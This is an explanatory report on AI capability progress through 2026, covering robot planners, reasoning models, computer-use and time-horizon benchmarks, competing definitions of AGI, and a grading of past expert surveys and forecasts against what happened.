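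Later that year, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) split the work between two models. If the user wants a suitcase packed for London, a planning model can look up the weather, choose a rain jacket and write an instruction in plain language. An action model turns the instruction into movements, and the planner uses the camera to check whether the step worked. On eight long tasks, the pair often scored near 80% on a measure that gives credit for partial progress, while the action model alone never scored above 44%. When Google DeepMind used an ordinary Gemini model as the planner, planning failures rose from 9% to 25.5%, so a good general model was not necessarily a good robot planner.

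*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced an action model that controls a humanoid robot's entire body, including walking and crouching, and can tie knots and seal a plastic bag. Parada acknowledged that the robots still needed to get faster and were less dexterous than humans.

Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* (2026) lists text, images, video and audio as inputs to the new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, and text as its only output. To move a robot, the planner calls the action model as a tool, much as a chatbot calls a web search. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, reported that it could identify the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It was much weaker at judging how far along a task was, choosing the right one of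 five progress levels 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A robot that misjudges its progress may move on too early or repeat a finished step.

### Written working, from mathematics to images

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning at length. Planning before acting was one use of this technique.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an equation, and a program finds that two have the right answer. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The method DeepSeek used for its R1 model compares each attempt with its group:

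advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The right attempts get an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and the wrong ones get about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, no attempt differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

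The reward depends only on the final answer, but training on it also changes how the model reaches it. DeepSeek reported that during such training its R1-Zero model improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, while its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Longer answers help because a transformer does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token. A model that answers at once has to find the result in a single pass through its layers. Writing out the steps gives it thousands of passes, and attention lets later passes use the results of earlier ones. The model can also check its steps and correct mistakes before it gives a final answer.

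Written reasoning about an image can't recover detail that the encoder has already lost. In a photograph of 3,360 by 3,360 pixels, for example, a pressure gauge might take up 336 by 336. LLaVA-1.5 would shrink the whole photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, so the gauge would be about 34 pixels wide and cover roughly six of the encoder's 576 patches. If a program first crops the original photograph to the gauge, the gauge fills all 576.

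OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop, enlarge or rotate a picture in the middle of its reasoning. It issued a command, a program carried it out, and the new picture joined the sequence. The model could then continue reasoning with about a hundred times as many patches for the part that mattered. Reading instruments has become a standard use. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) gave the needle of a pressure gauge as an example of what a robot must interpret, and Hansen and Xu tested the next version on ten types of instrument.

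Even without cropping, written working improves answers about space. *Gemini Robotics* introduced ERQA, a set of 400 multiple-choice questions about pictures of the kind a robot might need to answer, such as where an arm is heading. When the prompt told models to reason step by step, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score rose from 48.3% to 54.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 35.5% to 45.8%. The gains are real but much smaller than the gains from reasoning in mathematics. (These models had not had the long reinforcement training of o3, so the prompt probably understates what reasoning can add.)

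*Gemini Robotics 1.5* found that longer reasoning helped its planner more with questions about images and video than with pointing at objects. Extra reasoning barely changed the scores of the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash on these spatial tests. Skill at mathematical reasoning apparently doesn't carry over to spatial reasoning without training on spatial problems.

### Using a computer

A computer screen is a convenient place for a model to act because the input is an image and the output can be short text. Suppose the task is to add page numbers to a document. A program sends the model the instruction and a screenshot. The model writes out some reasoning and then a command such as click(212, 64), where the numbers are the coordinates of the Insert menu. The program clicks there and sends back a new screenshot of the open menu. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or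 reaches a step limit.

*OSWorld* (2024) introduced the best-known test of this ability, with 369 tasks in real applications such as browsers, spreadsheets and image editors. According to *AgentStore* (2024), its developers wrote some of the tasks and took others from forums and tutorials. One script sets up the computer for each task and another checks the result, so any method that produces the correct result counts. Early agents often needed help to find things on the screen. The agent in *Agent S* (2024) received a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text description of the buttons and fields. The strongest models of 2026 did not use an accessibility tree.

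According to the research group Epoch AI, the best score on OSWorld rose from 24.5% at the end of 2024 to 72.6% at the end of 2025, above the median forecast of 60%. Gentic.news puts the human baseline at 72.4% and describes it as an expert score, but OSWorld's developers tested students who had not seen the tasks before.

The apparent tie with humans at the end of 2025 flatters the models. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results for a corrected version of the test, shows that the 72.6% came from a system that made ten attempts at each task and selected one. With a single attempt, the same system scored 66.0%. A fairer way to follow progress is to compare single models from one company, each with 100 steps and no ability to run code:

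| Model | Date of test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |

By this measure, a single model passed the human baseline a few months into 2026. The highest score on the leaderboard in August 2026 was 90.2%, from an agent system that could also run code.

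The software around a model affects these scores substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 42.9% when it had 15 steps instead of 100. Gentic.news reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.8% with a repaired zoom tool and a higher limit on how much text it could write per turn.

Most OSWorld tasks are short, so its developers have made a harder version. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and Epoch AI reports that each has about 27 checkpoints on average. The best full-completion rate that Steel.dev tracks is 32.0%, although agents pass more than 75% of checkpoints by partial score. If agents had an independent 75% chance of passing each checkpoint, they would complete a task with 27 checkpoints only about 0.04% of the time (0.75²⁷). Their mistakes must therefore be concentrated in some of the tasks. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026)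 lists a higher full-completion rate of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Steel.dev notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for its run.

### Time horizons

METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human working time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A simple version of the curve is

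p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon. A model with a horizon of one hour would then succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. (METR also estimates how steeply each model's curve falls.)

In March 2025 METR reported a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the longest horizon would have reached a little over three hours a year later. In February 2026 METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. Even the low end is well above the old trend. By early March, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) called a January forecast of the year's time horizon clearly too conservative.

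The very wide interval is a sign that METR was running out of tasks long and hard enough to measure the strongest models. A 50% success rate is also too low for most work, and on the simple curve, the horizon for 80% success is only a quarter as long. The human times come from people new to each task, who may need longer than an employee who knows the code.

METR's reliance on software tasks is a more serious limit. Most of its tasks involve programming, machine learning or computer security, and programs can score them. A horizon of many hours on such tasks doesn't carry over to other work. OSWorld 2.0 tasks take a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and even models released months after Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer than half of them. OSWorld 2.0 may be graded more strictly than METR's tasks, since every checkpoint must pass, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the same models have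 a much shorter horizon when they work through a screen.

### Uneven progress in 2026

AI progressed fastest in mathematics. Planned Obsolescence reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, a year after every model had failed the hardest problem. AI agents also settled more than a dozen open research questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples.

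Video games test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar environment over many hours, and the results were mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps spread over months. In June, Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, close to what a ten-year-old might need. On *Slay the Spire 2*, a newer card game with less written about it, agents using software built for the game won 6 of 10 games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. A good human player with 50 hours of practice would do much better.

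Ordinary projects that involve other people were further behind. As of August, the blog Planned Obsolescence reported no known case of an AI organising a typical wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, and said it was unclear whether one had managed a child's birthday party. Models seem able to do each part of planning a party, such as writing invitations or ordering a cake, so the difficulty is probably keeping the whole project on course for weeks. The blog also notes that its test tasks were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Models may therefore do worse on vaguer work than these results suggest.

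Robots performed the shortest tasks. In July 2026, Parada presented sequences "lasting several minutes" as an advance, while software agents could complete work that would take a person many hours.

Much of this pattern follows from how models learn. A program can check a proof or run a piece of code in seconds, so a model can make millions of attempts. Tasks on a computer screen are slower, but developers can run thousands of copies and reset them all. A real robot has to carry out each attempt in real time, and someone has to put the objects back afterwards. Simulation reduces this time and labor, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that over 90% of the test runs during development took place in simulation, though the final tests still needed real robots. The web doesn't supply the missing experience either, because a written description of tying a knot leaves out the forces that the fingers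 need to apply.

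## How generality is defined and measured

An AI that gets perfect scores at olympiads but has never organised a wedding may or may not count as general. It depends on the test, and so does the date when people expect general AI to arrive. One closely followed test is a question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts and build up a record of accuracy. Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020 and asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The system has to do four things that, according to the question, a typical college-educated person could easily do:

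1. Pass a Turing test consistently, at the standard required for the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT (the American college entrance exam) from about 2015 to 2020. It must work only from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
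4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

One unified system, rather than a bundle of separate programs, has to meet all four criteria. It should therefore be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or name the objects on the screen while it plays a game. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of the author's choice vote. The date that counts is the day the system's abilities became public, even if the vote comes much later.

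### The four criteria in 2026

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes a March 2025 result in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they took real people for human. Those conversations lasted only five minutes. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest last held in 2019, offered a silver prize for the first program that judges couldn't distinguish from a person in text, but nobody ever won it. Current models probably meet the silver prize's criterion in spirit, but nobody can run the test as written. A panel would have to decide how long and how hostile an equivalent test should be.

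Interpreting the pronoun in a Winograd sentence requires some knowledge of the world. In "The kettle doesn't fit in the cupboard because it is too tall", *it* means the kettle, but if *tall* becomes *low*, *it* means the cupboard. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, just short of the required 90%. Models have improved so much since then that they almost certainly meet this criterion.

The SAT mathematics is also easy for models by now. GPT-4 scored 700, and 600 was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016. The limit on training data is the harder part, because outsiders can't confirm that a model has seen fewer than ten SAT papers when old ones are all over the web and developers don't publish full lists of their training text. The question's 2026 wording omits this limit, so under that wording the criterion is no obstacle.

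*Montezuma's Revenge* is harder to judge. The player must find keys and avoid traps for a long time before the score changes, so a program that learns by trial and reward gets very little feedback. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames, and the first programs to master the game needed billions of frames. One participant in the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet "no" because of this game and the requirement for a unified system.

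Models have since become much better at games. Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently an agent learns unfamiliar interactive environments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best models went from struggling with the card game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty in six months. A current model might well explore all 24 rooms if someone set up a proper attempt, but developers have little to gain from beating a game from 1984. The panel would also have to decide what "learn" means for a model trained on web walkthroughs, and whether a language model still counts as "unified" when separate software takes its screenshots and presses its buttons.

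Metaculus has a second, stricter question, which drops the word "weakly". Its Turing test lasts two hours, the judges try to expose the machine, and both sides can send pictures and audio files. The system must also average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. When connected to suitable robot hardware, it must assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. The exam and programming requirements were demanding in 2020 and are now routine. Assembling the model car is still not routine, since Google DeepMind presented robot action sequences lasting several minutes as an advance in July 2026.

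### Why the dates moved both ways

The forecasts below are medians, so forecasters as a group thought it equally likely that the event would come before or after each date.

| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| February 2025 | 2026 | – |
| 30 June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | – |
| 5 September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
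| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 or later | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The largest change in the forecast for the weak question came early. The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. But between June 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date became more than 16 months later, even though models improved a great deal.

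Much of this delay may have come simply from time passing without a qualifying system. In June 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the date would fall before 20 November 2025, 50% before 7 February 2027 and 75% before 4 December 2029. If no system had qualified by 20 November and the forecasters had learned nothing else, they would have had to rule out the first 25%. The new median would split the remaining 75% in half, which puts it at the old 62.5% mark. That is July 2028 if the probability is spread evenly between the 50% and 75% dates. The same calculation for 20 June 2026 gives roughly March 2029, but the actual Metaculus median that day was nine months earlier than that. The forecasters had therefore probably become somewhat more optimistic, even though their median date had moved later.

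After June 2026, the Metaculus medians for both questions moved earlier, the strict one by more than two years, which passing time can't explain. The most likely cause is the series of stronger models that summer, but Metaculus doesn't ask forecasters for their reasons. Its users can vote on "key factors", but the votes are little help in explaining the forecasts. In October 2025, the two factors with the most votes on the Metaculus page were a Chinese war over Taiwan, which was listed as making the date earlier, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

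The strict date in the last row is over three years later than the weak one, and other definitions put the dates much further apart. Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) compares two forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) made in the same year. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted AGI in 2027 but did not define it, and Lee objects that nobody will know how to grade that forecast. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast was 2050.

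### Levels instead of a finish line

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale, *Levels of AGI*, in place of a single threshold. They separated performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard). *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the scale to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

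At the lowest level, Emerging, a system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Competent AGI must match the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, Expert AGI the 90th and Virtuoso AGI the 99th, while Superhuman AGI must outperform everyone. A narrow system can rank high within its field. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, counts as Virtuoso Narrow AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the general systems of about 2024 were only Emerging AGI on this scale.

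The scale is hard to apply because it has no fixed list of tasks. A 2026 model is probably Expert or better on most of a list of exams and programming tasks, but it may not even be Competent on a list of jobs such as running a wedding or repairing a boiler. Robot skills make a system more general on this account, but they aren't required, even for the top level.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected that the scale divides performance into fine grades but generality only into "narrow" and "general". They proposed five grades of breadth, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets beside the original levels. Three years after publishing the levels, Google DeepMind was still working out how to measure them. Its paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) found that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or reliably compare models with people, and it proposed a list of cognitive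 abilities to test.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and only a score of 100 counts as AGI.

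| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Memory accounts for 30 of the 100 points. The storage tests include recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday and applying a format that the user explained earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on storage. The retrieval tests measure fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and whether the model invents things. If asked about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, it should answer that there was no such campaign.

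Vision and hearing have 10 points each, and 8 of the 10 points for working memory also require pictures, sound or both, so a system that handled only text could score at most 72. Helen Keller would have lost at least the 20 points for vision and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are one choice among many, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes much the same criticism of the whole approach. The proponents take the ten abilities from an outside theory that they can't adjust to suit a verdict, but they do choose the weights, how to treat modalities and how to add up the scores.

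The results also depend on what counts as "the system". Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero points for vision because it had "no ability to perceive or generate images". That is true only of the text-only version, because OpenAI made image input widely available in September 2023. GPT-5 returned only text, so its points for a natural voice and for generating pictures apparently belong to ChatGPT, the app, which passed those jobs to other models. Vision and hearing account for 10 of the 30 points gained between the two models.

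Adding up the points lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responded with a family of averages that punish weak spots:

AGI_p = [ (s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10 ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of their maximum. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5 and 27% for GPT-4. With p = 0.5, GPT-5 gets 49% and GPT-4 gets 15%. As p approaches zero, the overall score also approaches zero if any of the ten scores is zero, as GPT-5's score for storage was.

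A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, plotted by release date, would reach 100 points around the start of 2029. That is a poor forecast, because the gains came from abilities that were improving quickly, while storage hadn't improved at all. Hendrycks and colleagues expected in October 2025 that no system would reach 100 within a year, and they were probably right. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve with repeated attempts at a complex board game. The results suggested that models still struggled to learn from experience.

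### The argument that general AI is already here

In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. They start from the premise that people have general intelligence, and that we recognise it in one another by what a person can do, without examining the person's brain or expecting expertise in everything. They want machines to be judged by the same standard.

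Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, about what a Turing test requires. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues argue that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be necessary because hardly any human reaches it. They also accuse sceptics of naming a new requirement each time a model meets the old one.

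Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made the same claim earlier. It compared the language models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose. On this view, the 2023 models were already general, and later models would improve on them.

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and that the question is a bigger problem than their answer. The difference between the terms matters for forecasts because many people who give a date for AGI mean a machine that could replace most workers, and a model can have a good deal of general intelligence without being able to do that. Chen and colleagues qualify their conclusion with "by reasonable standards", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and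 the dispute is largely about which standards are reasonable.

Memory is a more substantial objection. Even a clever worker would soon lose the job if they forgot each day's instructions overnight. Chen and colleagues could cite Henry Molaison, an American who could hardly form new memories after brain surgery in 1953 but still scored above average on intelligence tests. Nobody concluded that he had lost his general intelligence. But he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life, which supports the critics' point that memory matters for usefulness.

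Chen and colleagues' evidence is weakest for "practical reasoning". Exams and olympiads supply well-defined problems, whereas the best agents of 2026 still failed most of the longer computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Chen and colleagues make a good case that the models are general in the sense of doing many kinds of task, but there is much less evidence that the models have human-level competence across ordinary work.

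### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI measures general capability but sets no threshold for general intelligence. As of mid-2026, its Epoch Capabilities Index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Such an index is needed because benchmarks saturate. A test that distinguished between the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026, and few tests suit both.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and relates them by

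expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Suppose model A has taken tests 1 and 2, and model B has taken tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 show which model is stronger and by how much, so the difficulty of tests 1 and 3 can be compared even though no model has taken both. A program looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

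A test's slope affects how well it can distinguish between strong models. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A rise in capability from 169 to 174 should lift a model's score from about 87% to 91% on WeirdML, but only from 99.3% to 99.8% on ARC-AGI, a difference that a few chance errors could hide.

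Those two capability values are real. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. Gemini 3 Pro had led with 154 at the end of 2025, so the top score rose by roughly 20 points over the following year, compared with a rate of about 15 points a year at the end of 2025. They add that the pace had already increased when developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024, and that Fable 5.2 was above even this newer trend. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

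A single number hides differences between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gave Astra 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The scale also includes no human score. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried to add people, but this was difficult because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The index can therefore show whether progress is speeding up, but not when a model will reach human level.

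Very little of the index tests anything except text. Most of the benchmarks consist of written questions, mathematics or code, and even ARC-AGI, which people see as coloured grids, usually reaches a language model as rows of digits. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and computer security, but none for vision or hearing. A model needs only four suitable benchmark scores to get a rating, and all four can come from text benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record rating, although it can't take in sound.

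### One model under several definitions

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, shows how much results on these tests can differ. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the model accepts text and images, outputs only text, and easily led on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. Smol AI puts its Epoch index score at 159, nine points above GPT-5.

Opus 5 meets the standard of Chen and colleagues. They judged that models available before February 2026 already met it, and Opus 5 is stronger. It can't pass the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, because its maximum score is 85 out of 100. It loses 10 points because it can't hear, 2 more because it can't remember sounds, and 3 because it can't produce images or video. It also fails the strict Metaculus question, since it couldn't listen to an audio file from a judge. Whether it passes the weak question, which doesn't involve sound, depends mainly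 on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

If Anthropic attached a separate speech program to Opus 5 and the graders treated the combination as one system, as they apparently did with ChatGPT, Opus 5 could gain up to 12 points without getting any better at thinking. All of mathematics is worth fewer points than that. The weak Metaculus question has a rule against combining separate programs in this way.

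## How well surveys, tournaments and trend models predicted the pace

Forecasters can avoid most of the argument about what counts as general AI by asking about particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has done this in several surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Other groups have run forecasting contests, and a few researchers have built models that predict dates from trends in computing. Many of the shorter-range predictions can now be checked.

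### What AI researchers expected

The first survey, in 2016, asked 352 researchers about 32 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

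Levermore (2023) graded the first kind of answer in February 2023. The median answers implied that about 9 of the 32 tasks would be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that AI had managed 10.

A forecaster can get that total right while misjudging which tasks come first. The Brier score is a stricter test. It averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers gave AI a 90% chance of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker within 5.5 years. It did, so the error is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. For writing simple Python code, they gave a 10% chance within 3 years and 50% within 10, and Levermore rounded their forecast down to 10%. AI managed that too, so the error is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81.

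The corrected average score over all 32 tasks is 0.21. An earlier version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gave 0.19. Levermore then reversed two verdicts that readers had questioned, one about the game StarCraft and one about explaining a program's moves.

The score is less impressive than the total of 9 against 10. The squared errors add up to 6.8, or about 0.21 per task, and 4.86 of that total comes from six tasks that Levermore counted as 10% forecasts and that happened anyway. Giving every task the same 28% chance, or 9 in 32, would have scored about 0.22. Rounding accounts for part of the error because it turned many forecasts of 15% or more into 10%. Levermore also tried making every forecast 1.5 times sooner or later, and both changes made the score worse. The researchers apparently had the overall speed about right but only a weak idea of the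 order in which the tasks would be achieved.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Alexander graded the same list in June 2023 and compared it with a second survey from 2022. Each forecast below is the year by which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of success.

| Kind | Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
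| Language | Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Language | Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Language | Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Language | Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 2023 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Sound | Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
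| Images | Sort unfamiliar objects into groups | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Images | Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 |
| Images | Recognise an object after one labelled picture | 2024 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Physical | Fold laundry as well as shop staff | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Physical | Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |

In 2016 the researchers expected robots to fold laundry more than four years before programs could write simple Python code. Programs wrote the code first, and in July 2026 Google DeepMind still described its robots as slower and less dexterous than people. Most of the language and image tasks came on time or early. (Current models can probably also do the translation and single-picture tasks, so those came a few years late at most.)

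The survey asked what laboratories could do, so some of the "not reached" verdicts may be too harsh. For example, respondents thought AI had a 90% chance of beating the best human players at the mobile game *Angry Birds* within six years. It hadn't by 2023, but few laboratories had much reason to try.

### The second survey and the third

AI Impacts repeated the questions between June and August 2022, with 738 respondents. ChatGPT came out about four months after the survey closed. According to Alexander, three judges ruled that ChatGPT could do five more of the tasks, which the median forecasts had put 4 to 10 years away. The median forecast for AI reaching World Series of Poker level was 2027, although the poker program Pluribus had already beaten top professionals in 2019.

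The verdicts on ChatGPT are generous. Two of the five tasks were to answer factual questions better than an expert who could search the web, but the first ChatGPT couldn't search the web and often made things up. A stricter judge might have waited a year or two for a better model. Even that later date would be earlier than the respondents expected, and stricter judging wouldn't explain the answer about poker.

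Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, such as five or ten, and would have chosen the same number in any year. If so, the predicted date for a task should have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas it shouldn't have moved at all if respondents had fixed dates in mind. The median change was three years, halfway between the two. Respondents also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected order and the actual one. On Alexander's account, the 2016 group did well partly because five to ten years happened to be about right for many tasks at the time.

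The third survey was much larger. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the group wrote to 18,459 working email addresses in October 2023, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses. The surveys also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these results:

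| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every *occupation* by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The surveys' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Surveying more conferences doesn't fully explain the change, because authors from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to those of the other authors.

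The wording of the question changed the forecasts even more than ChatGPT did. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. Asking about occupations instead of tasks added almost 70 years, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The fall from 2060 to 2047 is good evidence that researchers came to expect faster progress, but 2047 itself means little because another reasonable wording would have produced a very different year.

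Their worst misjudgement was about mathematics. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. When AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, their median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, AI appears to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

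### The 2022 tournament

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, so another approach is to ask superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions in forecasting contests. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants explained and debated their forecasts for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments. The superforecasters and the experts did not change each other's views much.

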